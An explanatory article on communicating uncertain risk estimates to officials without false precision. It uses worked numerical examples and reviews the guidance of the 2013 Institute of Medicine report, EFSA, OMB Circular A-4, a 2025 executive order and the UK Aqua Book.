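# Presenting uncertain risk estimates to decision makers without false precision

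## What false precision is and what a decision maker needs to know

Officials often have to act on risks that nobody understands well, such as a new chemical in drinking water, an animal virus that might begin to spread between people, or a machine with no operating history. Analysts help them by preparing risk estimates, which describe how likely a harm is, how large it would be, or both. False precision means stating such an estimate more exactly, or with a narrower range, than the evidence allows. Analysts can also err the other way and hedge a usable estimate so heavily that readers think the analysts don't know. Psychologists, decision analysts and several government bodies have studied how to present uncertain estimates in words and graphics so that readers trust them about as much as they deserve.

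To illustrate the difficulty, suppose an official reads two briefs, and in each the analyst estimates a 1% chance per year that a machine will fail.

One brief bases its estimate on records of 100 failures in 10,000 machine-years (say, 2,000 machines over five years), a rate of 1%. A count of 100 independent failures varies by chance by about its square root, which is 10, and twice that in either direction covers about 95% of the chance variation. The records are therefore consistent with a true rate between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. The other brief bases its estimate on one engineer, who looked at the drawings for a design that nobody has built or tested and said "about 1%".

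The 1% in each brief is a point estimate, a single figure for an uncertain quantity. The 0.8% to 1.2% is a range, a lower and an upper figure with a stated meaning. Here, it means that the method captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. If pressed for her own range, the engineer might say there is a 90% chance that the rate is between 0.1% and 10%. The ends of her range are two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) apart.

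Likelihood is how probable an analyst judges the event to be, and it is the same in both briefs. Confidence is how good the evidence and agreement behind that judgment are, and it differs greatly between the briefs. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) make this distinction for political judgment generally in *Analytic Confidence*. They point out that people who argue about an election forecast are arguing partly about the probability and partly about how much to trust it, and that they have to settle the second question before anyone can know whether the forecast was accurate.

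### What the official cannot see in "1%"

A reader given only a single figure cannot tell how wide the plausible range is, how good the evidence is, or whether informed people disagree and about what.

Suppose the official runs 500 machines. If they are the old type, she should plan for an average of four to six failures a year. If they are the engineer's new type, the average could be anywhere from one failure every two years to fifty a year. An ordinary repair budget covers the old machines. For the new ones she would want a contingency fund, a small first order, or a contract clause on who pays for failures, but she would have no reason to ask for any of these if she were told only "1%".

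An official who cares only about average losses and has to decide once needs only one figure, but that figure has to be the average. A best guess usually isn't the average when the range covers orders of magnitude. Suppose the engineer's belief follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1%, with a 90% chance that the true rate is between 0.1% and 10%. The average of that curve is about 2.6%, because a rate of 10% would add far more failures than a rate of 0.1% would remove. An official who multiplies 500 machines by 1% expects five failures a year, but the engineer's beliefs imply thirteen.

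Officials also rarely have to make a permanent decision. They could learn a lot by running 100 of the new machines for a year. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 1 in 38,000, so a year without failures would nearly rule out the top of the engineer's range. The same trial with the old machines would add only 1% to an already long record. Whether to pay for more evidence therefore depends almost entirely on how much confidence the current estimate deserves, which the point estimate does not convey.

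The quality of the evidence depends partly on the track record of whoever produced the estimate. Baruch Fischhoff's essay *Communicating Uncertainty* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2012) contrasts two groups of forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probabilities from foreign policy experts for many years, checked them against events, and concluded that the experts were generally overconfident. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Forecasters whose percentages match the frequencies are called calibrated. A decision maker therefore has reason to discount a 70% estimate from Tetlock's experts, but not one from the weather service. The engineer has no record to check because the design is untested.

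Her range needs widening too, because people who put a range on their own judgment tend to make it too narrow, which psychologists call overprecision. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, notes that the 90% ranges people give contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. So the official should treat 0.1% to 10%, wide as it looks, as the narrowest range to allow for.

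A single estimate can also hide disagreement. If the analyst had asked two engineers and they had answered 0.1% and 10%, pooling (combining several people's estimates into one) could have produced 1%, a figure neither of them believes. Knowing why they differ would help the official more. Perhaps one thinks a single fault could disable both the main valve and its backup, while the other thinks the valves would fail independently. The official could order a test to settle that question.

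A survey of experts shows how much a headline figure can leave out. In October 2005, with avian flu in the news, the epidemiologist Larry Brilliant called a meeting of public health experts and technology experts. Fischhoff's 2012 essay reports the probabilities they had given beforehand that the H5N1 virus would become able to spread efficiently between humans within three years. The public health experts generally said around 10%, with a minority who went higher. The technology experts, whom Fischhoff calls as smart a lay audience as one could imagine, gave higher probabilities. He suspects they saw how worried the specialists were and inferred that the event must be likely. But the specialists could be worried at 10%, because the respondents also expected the virus to kill about 15% of those it infected. If Fischhoff is right, the technology experts mistook concern about severity for a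 sign of high likelihood. He adds that the probability itself appeared nowhere in the extensive press coverage.

### Too much faith and too little

Fischhoff and Davis (2014) warn in *Communicating scientific uncertainty* that unless scientists communicate uncertainty effectively, decision makers "may put too much or too little faith" in the science. In a column for SciDev.Net, Fischhoff, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the harm each error does. People who overestimate what scientists know become too bold, gamble without realizing it, and miss signs that things are going wrong, as when patients expect too much of a new procedure or farmers pin too much hope on a new seed. People who underestimate what scientists know become too hesitant and spend time and money waiting for certainty that never comes, as when they insist on absolute proof of climate change or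 vaccine safety.

In the machine case, an official with too much faith in the estimate reads the engineer's 1% as if it came from records, orders 500 machines, budgets for five failures and sets up no monitoring. An official with too little faith reads "0.8% to 1.2%", a range drawn from records, notices that the analyst is unsure, and sends the brief back for further study. Suppose a safety guard pays for itself whenever the failure rate exceeds 0.5%. The whole range is above that, so further study could not reasonably change the decision, and machines keep failing in the meantime.

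Even the engineer's estimate, which spans two orders of magnitude, may be good enough to act on. If a cheaper guard pays for itself at any rate above 0.05%, it is worth buying at every rate in her range. The more expensive guard has a threshold of 0.5%, which falls inside her range, so a trial could change the answer. The guide *Making Sense of Uncertainty* makes the general point that people need to know when incomplete knowledge affects a decision and when it doesn't. To tell whether an estimate is usable, an official has to compare its range with the point at which her choice would change, so the analyst has to know roughly what that choice is.

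This is why Fischhoff and Davis sort uncertainty by the decision it serves. Some people need a signal for whether to act, such as whether to evacuate before a hurricane. They need to know how the estimate compares with a threshold for action, and how bad a false alarm would be compared with a miss. Others are choosing among fixed options, as patients do between treatments, and need to know whether the uncertainty is large enough to reverse the ranking. Still others are learning how something works so that they can create options. Carnegie Mellon University's 2014 summary of the paper, *The Science of Science Communication*, gives the regulation of nanotechnology as an example. These people need to know the sources of the uncertainty more than its size, because a regulator who knows which part of the evidence is weak can write a rule around it. Fischhoff and Davis therefore propose that the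 analyst identify the facts that bear on the recipient's decision, work out the kinds and size of uncertainty in those facts, draft a message, and then check whether it worked.

Some people hide or exaggerate uncertainty on purpose. *The Science of Science Communication III* (2018), the National Academy of Sciences' record of a colloquium, cites the tobacco industry, which argued that the health effects of smoking were uncertain. *Fostering trustworthy information* (2025) treats hiding uncertainty and strategically magnifying it as the same kind of irresponsible practice. It also notes that users of research often cannot tell which uncertainties are academic details and which matter for policy, a problem that remains even when everyone is honest. A conscientious analyst who lists twenty caveats as if they were equally important may leave an official about as hesitant as a lobbyist who deliberately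 exaggerates uncertainty would.

It is hard to say how often officials make either error. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, found no systematic empirical study of how telling people about gaps in existing knowledge affects their decisions. It cites scattered results, including an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine they could book a holiday package. Students who did not know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book than those who knew, and were willing to pay a small sum to put off the choice. This fits the picture of the hesitant official, but the participants were students and the holiday was hypothetical.

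### How analysts end up with one number

Analysts usually know that their estimates are uncertain, but that information is often lost in reporting. A summary table that compares ten risks has one cell for each, so the two machine briefs would show the same number. A headline has room for one figure. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) observed that uncertainty analyses at the US Environmental Protection Agency often sat in appendixes, while the summary tables did not necessarily show the ranges. Multiplication can also add meaningless digits. If an analyst applies the engineer's "about 1%" to a fleet of 1,037 machines, the spreadsheet returns 10.37 failures a year. The last two digits come from the exact count of machines and carry no information about how often they fail.

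Officials also ask for "the number" or a plain verdict. EFSA, the European Food Safety Authority, has responded to the complaint that decision makers want to hear "safe" or "not safe" and have no use for a probability. It replies that "safe" already implies some acceptable level of certainty. Once someone defines that level, scientists can give a plain yes or no. Suppose the official defines an acceptable machine as one that analysts are at least 95% sure fails less than 2% of the time each year. The machines with the long record pass. The engineer's design does not, because she is only about 69% sure, based on the bell curve described above. The official gets a plain answer for each, and the answers still reflect the difference in evidence.

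Analysts also leave out uncertainty partly because of what they believe about their readers. At the National Academy of Sciences colloquium, the economist Charles Manski called this habit "incredible certitude" and argued that scientific evaluations of public policies should state the limits of knowledge explicitly. Economists who advise governments commonly defend the habit as pragmatic because, they say, the public cannot or will not cope with uncertainty. An analyst can always reach a single figure by adding assumptions, but each strong assumption makes the figure less believable as well as more definite. EFSA says that many risk managers and members of the public do want to know about uncertainty, and that decision makers need to know about it regardless to decide rationally.

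Fischhoff adds in a 2012 essay that experts may expect to be punished for candour if they work for people who reward bravado, and that many have not been trained to summarize what they don't know. He also describes experts who refuse to put a probability on their doubts because they think a number would convey too much precision. But if they say nothing, the official still has to guess how strong the evidence is.

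### The readers, and the people in the experiments

The relevant readers are agency heads, ministers, legislators and their staff. Fischhoff notes that officials who receive a personal briefing can ask questions, and that elite decision makers can demand clarity from the experts who serve them, while ordinary citizens have little defence against an ambiguous message. But he also notes that officials may choose to act with exaggerated confidence to win a political debate, or with exaggerated hesitancy to avoid responsibility. Such an official may understand a range and still use only the end that suits her.

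Most experiments on communicating uncertainty have tested people other than decision makers. A 2011 review by David Spiegelhalter and colleagues, cited by the Institute of Medicine, found that the research consisted mostly of small studies, often on students or self-selected samples. Larger studies have appeared since. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020) reported experiments that included a national sample, but the participants were members of the British public. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) still described how to convey uncertainty to non-scientists as under-researched, and called for studies of whether the target audience understands the information and finds it useful for decisions.

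It is also unclear in which direction results from students would mislead. Fischhoff's 2012 essay lists features of laboratory tasks that can improve or worsen performance. A clearly described task removes the distractions of ordinary life, which may help people decide well, but it may also remove useful context, such as what others are choosing. Low stakes reduce both stress and motivation. A minister reading about a real risk, with advisers in the room and an election coming, differs from a student volunteer in all these respects.

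## What the 2013 report and later guidance ask of analysts

Government bodies have not been able to wait for better experiments on officials before telling their analysts how to present uncertain estimates. The most detailed American attempt at such guidance began with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which bases its pollution limits partly on estimates of the harm pollution does. EPA asked the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, for advice. The Institute's committee published its advice in 2013 as *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty*.

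### What EPA asked and what the committee found

EPA paid for the study and asked how its managers and their state and local partners should act when a risk estimate is uncertain, and whether other public health agencies had better tools. It also asked which ways of communicating uncertainty would help risk managers, journalists and citizens understand the information and use it properly. The Institute of Medicine committee was to answer from the available literature, theory and experience, using its "best judgment and rationale".

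The committee interpreted the questions more broadly than earlier advisers, who had concentrated on uncertainty in estimates of health risk. An EPA decision also depends on what a rule will cost and whether the technology to comply with it will be ready. In the machine example, an official deciding on a safety guard needs both the failure rate and the price of the guard. A careful range for the failure rate does her little good if the price is a guess presented as a firm quote.

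The committee also classified uncertainty by whether research can reduce it. Some uncertainty is variability, such as machines failing more often in dusty plants than in clean ones, and more data would describe that spread better without removing it. Some comes from limited knowledge, such as whether a laboratory wear test predicts failures in the field, and research can in principle reduce it. The committee reserved the term deep uncertainty for cases in which specialists fundamentally disagree about how something works and no study will settle the matter before the decision is due. It warned that even expert elicitation (a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists) is unlikely to be productive in those cases, because the parties don't accept the same model. Officials still have to decide, explain how they decided, and revisit the decision when they know more.

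The committee read EPA's documents on arsenic in drinking water, methylmercury, and the Clean Air Interstate Rule, a 2005 rule that capped emissions of sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides across 28 eastern states. EPA's analysts had done plenty of work on uncertainty, but much of it was in appendixes, and the ranges did not always appear in the summaries, the part busy officials are most likely to read. Almost all of this work concerned health risks and benefits, with little on costs.

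The Institute of Medicine also drew on a 2006 outside review by the economist Alan Krupnick and colleagues. They examined four of EPA's regulatory impact analyses (the documents in which a US agency sets out the expected costs and benefits of a rule), all for air pollution rules. They found more uncertainty analysis than before, but concluded that the documents did not adequately represent the uncertainty around best estimates and left it out of the primary analysis.

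EPA did sometimes publish ranges where readers would see them, but a table the committee reproduced shows that this is not always enough. The table compares two strategies for meeting standards on airborne particles in 2020. EPA expected the first to prevent 5,000 nonfatal heart attacks (95% confidence interval 2,500 to 7,500) and the stricter one to prevent 8,700 (4,300 to 13,000). Because the intervals overlap, an official could easily conclude that nobody knows which strategy prevents more heart attacks.

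The figures for separate age groups suggest otherwise. In nearly every group the interval runs about 50% either side of the central figure, and the ends of the eight groups' intervals add up almost exactly to the ends of the total. If the errors in the groups were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range for the first total would be only about 3,800 to 6,200. EPA's analysts must therefore have treated the error as common to all the groups. Uncertainty about how strongly particles affect the heart would produce a common error, and it would shift the estimates for both strategies up or down together. If it accounts for the full width of the intervals, the stricter strategy prevents more heart attacks at every point in the range, by somewhere between 1,800 and 5,500. The table omits this comparison, which an official choosing between the strategies would need most.

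The committee also found that worry about uncertainty had delayed some rulemaking, including work on dioxin, and that some analyses had not helped officials with the decision at hand.

### The recommendations on communication

The National Academies committee gives its advice in the report's closing chapter, *Synthesis and Recommendations*. Recommendation 1 covers "decision documents", which include both the papers EPA staff send to the decision maker and those the agency issues to announce its decision. These documents should identify the uncertainties in the health risk assessment, say which ones need attention, and discuss how they affect the decision. They should also state explicitly that uncertainty is inherent in science.

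The useful part of this is the link to the decision. In the example of the untested machine, the guard pays for itself above a failure rate of 0.5%. An analyst following Recommendation 1 would write that the two engineers disagree about whether a single fault can disable both the main valve and its backup, and that the guard is worth buying if it can but probably isn't if it can't. That is more informative to the official than a page of caveats. Stating that uncertainty is inherent in science is much less useful, because it is equally true of the machines with a record of 100 failures and so doesn't help her decide which brief to trust more.

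The committee still had a political reason for wanting agencies to discuss uncertainty. Opponents of a rule can cite any uncertainty as grounds for delay, and the committee thought an agency would be less vulnerable if it had already named the uncertainty and explained its decision. The committee also hoped readers would come to see such discussions as normal over time. This is plausible, but it had no evidence that this happens.

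The chapter also says that analysts should warn the decision maker as soon as possible if uncertainties are large enough to undermine a decision's credibility. They should do this before any document exists, while she can still change the schedule, the objectives or the budget.

Recommendation 3 covers costs and benefits. The committee thought EPA had sound guidance on cost-benefit analysis and that its economic models included sensitivity tests (reruns of the calculation with different assumptions). But it complained that the information was "often arcane, hard to locate, and technically very challenging to non-experts". It asked for descriptions suited to both experts and non-experts, even where no statute requires the analysis. One set of documents can serve both groups if the main text explains in plain terms where the uncertainty comes from and links to the full economic analysis.

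Under Recommendation 8.1, senior managers should be open about the basis of a decision, including how far uncertainty influenced it. The explanation needs to come from the officials themselves, because analysts can describe a range but only the person deciding knows whether she acted on the middle of it or the upper end. The choice can depend on the law, since some laws point an agency toward the best estimate, while others call for more caution and so for an upper limit. A reader who isn't told which one the agency used may mistake a deliberately cautious figure for the most likely one.

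In Recommendation 8.2, the committee asks EPA to say which uncertainties it can reduce in the near term and which it cannot. The risk analyst Vicki Bier argued in 2001 that officials should see uncertainty from lack of knowledge separately from natural variation, because only the first will shrink with study. Granger Morgan and Max Henrion had argued in their 1990 textbook that separating the two usually makes an analysis too complicated and confusing. The committee's wording avoids most of this difficulty because it calls for a plain statement of what research could settle soon, not two sets of calculations. For the untested machines, the statement would be that a year's trial of 100 machines would nearly rule out the worst case, but no trial would remove the difference between dusty plants and clean ones. An official who knows that can order the trial and set a date for revisiting her decision.

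None of this requires analysts to quantify everything. In Recommendation 7, the committee tied the amount of analysis to the decision and proposed asking whether perfect information could change the choice. If the agency would write the same rule whatever the exact relation between dose and harm, a more elaborate analysis of that relation isn't worth doing. The committee gave the example of melamine in infant formula, where a simple assessment was enough. Leaving out unnecessary analyses also helps readers, because fewer results compete for space in the summary.

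The last two recommendations on communication concern EPA's own capacity. In Recommendation 9.1, the committee asks the agency to fund or conduct research on communicating uncertainty to different audiences and for different kinds of decision, to compile the best practices, and to evaluate its own communications systematically. In Recommendation 9.2, it asks senior managers to check whether the agency has enough people trained in fields such as communication, decision analysis and economics. The related Recommendation 4, which appears elsewhere in the report, calls for research on how accurate EPA's past estimates of costs, benefits and technology were. With that research, the agency could tell an official how often its cost ranges had captured the true cost, for example nine times in ten or five times in ten, and she would know how far to widen the next one.

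### Why the committee would not name a best format

EPA had asked which techniques work, but the committee declined to pick one. It wrote that the best approach depends on the decision, the purpose of the communication, the type of uncertainty and the audience. It supported this with a list of the techniques' strengths and weaknesses, adapted from a 2007 review by Isaac Lipkus, which drew on the literature and consultations with risk communication specialists.

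On that list, numbers are precise, and readers can check and convert them, but people with weak arithmetic misread them. Words come naturally and carry a sense of direction, but one reader takes "likely" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 80%. Graphs hold attention and show patterns, but a poor design draws the eye to the wrong thing. The committee added that a weakness is a reason to adjust a format, not necessarily to avoid it.

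One listed strength of numbers is that they convey an "aura of scientific credibility". That aura makes false precision dangerous, because the engineer's 1% has it as much as the 1% drawn from records.

The committee's default advice is that analysts writing for decision makers should put a number beside any verbal phrase for probability. Technical audiences will often want specific figures, while people without that background may do better with graphs and an explanation of what the uncertainty means for the decision. For a mixed audience, a combination of numbers, words and graphs may be best. However, in one experiment the committee describes, people with some knowledge of statistics read graphs no better than people without it, so the division between experts and the public is less reliable than this advice implies.

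The committee found no definitive research that could support uniform recommendations for all audiences, and it quoted Ann Bostrom and Ragnar Löfstedt's 2003 judgment that risk communication was "still more art than science". Most of the studies concerned health risks. Little research existed on communicating uncertainty about costs or technology, although Recommendation 3 and several nearby recommendations ask EPA to do exactly that. The committee thought interactive graphics were promising, but nobody had yet tested them empirically. It found limited evidence that openness raises trust and somewhat better evidence that concealment lowers it.

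The thin evidence weakens some of the advice more than the rest. The case for telling officials how an uncertainty bears on their choice rests on what they need in order to decide, so that case would hold up against a good deal of unfavorable experimental evidence. The advice about which format suits which reader depends on how people read, so analysts have more reason to test a draft on a few of its intended readers before relying on it.

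### The 1989 report, the Dutch guidance and EFSA

Much of this advice had already appeared in 1989 in *Improving Risk Communication*, a report by the National Research Council, another arm of the National Academies. The report told agencies not to downplay uncertainty, to disclose disagreements among scientists, and to give some indication of how confident they were in their estimates and how much the uncertainty mattered. It also warned that a wide range can suggest to readers that a harm is a real possibility even when it is extremely unlikely.

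The 1989 report defined risk communication as an exchange in which agencies listen as well as speak. Fischhoff later satirized the field's slow progress toward this view in a series of slogans, from "All we have to do is get the numbers right" to "All we have to do is make them partners". The 2013 committee agreed with the earlier report and wanted the exchange to start when an agency first frames a problem. For an analyst serving one official, this mostly means asking what she has to decide, then choosing what to put in the summary.

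The older report is the more direct of the two about disagreement. None of the 2013 recommendations on communication explicitly calls for EPA to report that its experts disagree, although an agency that followed Recommendation 1 would often do so. The committee did cite the Food and Drug Administration's handling of the diabetes drug Avandia as a model. The FDA had communicated its scientists' disagreement about the evidence in a way that let the public follow the reasons for the final decision.

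*Uncertainty communication* (Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Wardekker, 2007), guidance from the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, considers how to report uncertainty when space is limited. It draws on literature reviews, a workshop and its authors' own research. Like the American committee, they held that analysts must choose their approach case by case, but they also listed the cases in which uncertainty deserves fuller reporting.

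Several of these concern the decision. Analysts should report more when

- the outcome is very uncertain and has a great impact on the policy advice;
- the estimate lies near a target, threshold or legal standard;
- an error in one direction would have entirely different consequences from an error in the other;
- there is a possibility of catastrophe or of morally unacceptable damage;
- stakeholders are in dispute, or the analysis contains value-laden assumptions that conflict with their views.

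The engineer's estimate meets at least the first two conditions, since her range includes the point at which the expensive guard pays for itself. The estimate from records is well away from that point, so one line on its uncertainty would be enough. If a brief has twenty caveats of equal weight, a list like this gives the analyst grounds for moving two of them to the front and the rest to the back.

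The Dutch list also includes cases that depend more on the audience: frightening or newsworthy subjects, persistent misunderstandings, weak confidence in the researchers, and findings of low risk that people are likely to distrust. These are sensible reasons to explain more, but analysts should be careful with them, because public suspicion doesn't change the quality of the evidence. If analysts dwell on doubts only when they expect hostility, officials will get a distorted idea of which estimates are weak.

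The Dutch guidance also recommends releasing information in layers, with a short, policy-focused account in the summary and the technical detail in background reports. The 2013 committee similarly suggested that EPA write summaries with hypertext links to the full analyses. Layering solves the problem of length, but EPA's appendixes were already a kind of layer, and the committee objected that people could read the top layer without learning that the estimate had a range.

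EFSA's 2019 guidance on communicating uncertainty divides audiences into entry, informed and technical levels. It makes EFSA's communicators responsible for the first two and the scientists who made the assessment responsible for the third. It then gives separate advice for each way of expressing uncertainty, such as a verbal description, a single probability, a range of probabilities or a full distribution. Analysts can look up the advice for the form they have and the reader they are writing for, which makes this the most practical of the documents to work from. EFSA based the advice on published studies and two of its own, and relied on reasoning and judgment where it had no evidence, much as the American committee had six years earlier.

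### The rules now in force

These documents are advice, but American agencies also work under instructions from the White House. The main one for regulatory impact analyses is Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews major rules before agencies issue them. In November 2023, OMB's *Issuance of Revised OMB Circular No. A-4, “Regulatory Analysis”* (2023) replaced the version in force since 17 September 2003. In January 2025, a White House executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directed OMB to revoke the new circular with all its appendices and reinstate the old one, so the 2003 text applies in 2026. In spring 2026, the Transportation Department issued procedures that follow the order, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026).

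The 2003 circular is stricter about false precision than most of the advice. It tells agencies to round figures to reflect the precision of the analysis, explaining that $220 million implies an accuracy of plus or minus $5 million, while $222 million implies plus or minus $0.5 million. By that standard, the 10.37 failures a year in the previous section's spreadsheet imply an accuracy of plus or minus 0.005 failures. The circular calls for low and high estimates alongside the central one, and requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for rules with annual effects of $1 billion or more. Where scientists disagree so fundamentally that nobody can defend a probability distribution, agencies should describe the results under several plausible scenarios and give the evidence for each.

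President Trump signed a second order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, on 23 May 2025. It applies beyond cost-benefit analysis to nearly all the science that federal agencies use or communicate. It defines "gold standard" science by nine properties, including being "communicative of error and uncertainty". Employees must acknowledge and document uncertainties in the science behind decisions, including how uncertainty carries through any model. When they communicate scientific information, they should convey the degree of uncertainty and mention any material assumptions behind a model's output. The order prescribes no format, so a range, a phrase or a graph could satisfy it.

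The order also requires employees to be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are, and directs agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" ones only where the law requires it or they are otherwise pertinent. It cites a right whale population projection that the fisheries service had thought very likely wrong, and a climate scenario that assumes more coal use than the estimated recoverable reserves. Telling readers how likely a scenario is agrees with what the 2013 committee wanted. Discouraging the use of unlikely scenarios is more dangerous, because unlikely outcomes can make up much of a risk and officials may not see them.

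On the bell curve used earlier for the engineer's estimate, there is only a 5% chance that the true failure rate exceeds 10%, but those unlikely rates account for about 40% of the average. If an analyst dropped them as too improbable, the average would fall from about 2.6% to about 1.7%, and the official with 500 machines would plan for eight failures a year instead of thirteen. The exception for pertinent scenarios leaves room to include these rates. An analyst who does should state their probability, as the order requires.

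The order also has an enforcement procedure, which the 2013 recommendations lacked. Each agency head must set up a process for handling alleged violations under a senior appointee, who can correct the information and may refer employees for discipline. So a political appointee, or someone acting as one, may judge whether a scientist has conveyed too much or too little certainty. Agency heads can ask OMB to waive requirements, and they decide how far the order applies to military, foreign and national security matters. Agencies' scientific integrity policies must also provide for dissenting viewpoints, but this protects debate inside the agency and doesn't require anyone to report the dissent to readers.

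The Treasury first published the Aqua Book, the general guidance for UK government analysts, in 2015. It followed the collapse of a rail franchise competition in 2012, when officials found serious flaws in the government's own modelling. Under the Aqua Book, analysts should identify, manage and communicate uncertainty throughout their work, and report the remaining uncertainty and limitations with the result. The official who commissions the analysis is also partly responsible for understanding the uncertainty. The Green Book, the Treasury's companion manual on appraising projects, adds the switching value, which suits a busy reader. This is the value that an uncertain input would have to reach before the preferred option changed. For the expensive guard it is the 0.5% threshold, which an official could compare with the engineer's range.

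The table compares the documents on four points. A dash means that the guidance leaves the point largely to the analyst.

| Guidance | Ranges | Confidence | Disagreement | Layers of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) | Do not minimize uncertainty | Indicate how confident the estimates are | Disclose it | – |
| Dutch guidance (2007) | Report more fully near a threshold or where errors are costly | Say how analysts handled the uncertainty and what anyone can do about it | Report more fully where stakeholders contest the assumptions | Short summary, technical background reports |
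| National Academies (2013) | Bound the uncertainty and say how it affects the decision | Say which uncertainties can soon be reduced; put numbers beside words | No direct rule | Plain summary with links to the full analysis |
| EFSA (2019) | Separate advice for single probabilities, ranges and distributions | Give experts' certainty as a percentage where possible | – | Entry, informed and technical levels |
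| Circular A-4 (2003 text) | Low, central and high estimates; formal analysis for billion-dollar rules | Round figures to match their precision | Present alternative scenarios | Standard summary table with the full analysis |
| White House order (May 2025) | Convey the degree of uncertainty, in any format | State how likely assumptions and scenarios are | Allow dissent within the agency | – |
| UK Aqua Book | Give results with their remaining uncertainty | State the limitations of the analysis | – | – |

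The documents are weakest on disagreement. Only the 1989 report explicitly tells agencies to disclose it, and the circular's scenarios are meant for extreme cases. An analyst could follow most of these documents and still give an official a pooled figure without mentioning that the engineers behind it disagreed.

### Whether agencies followed the advice

EPA adopted many of the National Research Council's 1989 ideas in its handbooks on risk communication, including a workbook that its research office published in 2007. But these handbooks were not agency-wide policies, and the Institute of Medicine committee could not tell how much EPA's offices used them. The committee read EPA's decision documents and reported in 2013 that they often lacked a robust discussion of uncertainty, even though the Council had told agencies 24 years earlier not to minimize it.

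Binding instructions did not guarantee adequate treatment of uncertainty either. The Clean Air Interstate Rule came out in March 2005, eighteen months after OMB issued the 2003 circular, and its costs and benefits were well above the billion-dollar threshold. Its impact analysis was one of the four that Krupnick and colleagues found inadequate. Yet the 2013 committee cited the summary of that analysis as a good example for journalists because it included a short discussion of the uncertainty. Both judgments can be right, because EPA included a passage about uncertainty, as the guidance called for, but carried the headline estimates through the main analysis much as it would have without one. The analysis would have passed a checklist that covered only whether a document discusses uncertainty.

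The evidence for the years since 2013 is indirect. The evaluation of EPA's communications called for in Recommendation 9.1 would be the obvious place to look, but the recommendation was not binding, and the committee set no deadline or measure that outsiders could use to check it. Agencies have meanwhile learned to use the vocabulary of uncertainty. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that in January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of an air pollution rule because, the agency said, its old method had communicated more certainty than was warranted.

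## Single figures, ranges and the choice to give no number

An analyst with an uncertain estimate can report a single figure, a range, or no figure, which EPA chose in January 2026. How good that choice was depends on how ranges are produced, how readers interpret them, and how they can go wrong.

### How a range arises and disappears

Suppose an official asks how likely a chemical plant is to spill into a river next year. The analyst multiplies the chance that a tank leaks (0.1), the chance that nobody notices the leak in time (0.2), and the chance that an unnoticed leak gets past the retaining wall (0.05), which gives 0.001, or 0.1% a year. The analyst doesn't know any of the three well but, for each, thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value lies between a third of the estimate and three times it.

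The range for the product depends on whether the errors are related. If they are independent, an overestimate of one factor will often offset an underestimate of another. The combined error can be calculated with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. A factor of three is about 1.1 on the natural logarithmic scale. If the errors follow a bell curve on that scale (a lognormal distribution), three independent errors combine to 1.1 times the square root of three, or about 1.9. This converts back to a factor of 6.7, so the range runs from about 0.015% to 0.67%.

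If all three figures are wrong in the same direction, their errors don't offset each other. The combined factor is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the range runs from 0.004% to 2.7%. The top of this range is four times as high as the top of the range for independent errors, although both ranges rest on the same three judgments and have a 90% chance of containing the true value. Partly correlated errors give a range between these two, such as roughly 0.007% to 1.5% for a correlation of 0.5 between each pair.

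Related errors are common. A plant that neglects maintenance will probably have leakier tanks, slower staff and a cracked wall, and an analyst who overrates the maintenance will set all three figures too low. Using the formula for independent errors by default ignores this connection. The opposite mistake is to multiply the three low ends together and the three high ends together "to be safe". If the errors are in fact independent, that range has more than a 99 in 100 chance of containing the truth, and an official who reads it as a nine-in-ten range will be more hesitant than she should be. A sentence such as "this range assumes that our errors about the tanks and the wall are unrelated" can prevent both mistakes.

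The range is lost when someone carries only the 0.1% forward. A colleague multiplies it by a clean-up cost of $50 million and enters $50,000 a year in a budget, where nothing shows how uncertain it is. With the narrower range, the entry would run from about $7,500 to $335,000, even if the $50 million were exact. As with the engineer's estimate, the average probability is higher than the middle value. It is about 0.2%, so the expected cost is nearer $100,000 a year.

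### Rounding, and what it costs

If the analyst refines the three figures to 0.12, 0.23 and 0.046, the spreadsheet shows 0.127%. As with the 10.37 failures a year, the extra digits mean almost nothing, and the evidence supports only "about 0.1%". The ends of the range need rounding too. Rounding them outward, to 0.01% and 0.7%, is safer, because raising the lower end from 0.015% to 0.02% would make the range narrower than the analyst judged it to be.

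Rounding can't replace a range, however. Under Circular A-4's rounding convention, "0.1%" implies a true value between 0.05% and 0.15%. The analyst's range is far wider, and no choice of digits can express a sevenfold uncertainty.

Coarse rounding also throws away information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman, Joshua Baker and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts of geopolitical events from a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored. They rounded the forecasts to coarser steps, including steps that match the probability phrases recommended to intelligence analysts, and scored both versions against what happened. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. This didn't depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or one scoring rule, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

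A digit that nobody could defend in a single case can still carry information over many forecasts. A forecaster who says 62% probably can't explain why she didn't say 60%, but over thousands of forecasts, the events she puts at 62% may happen slightly more often than those she puts at 60%.

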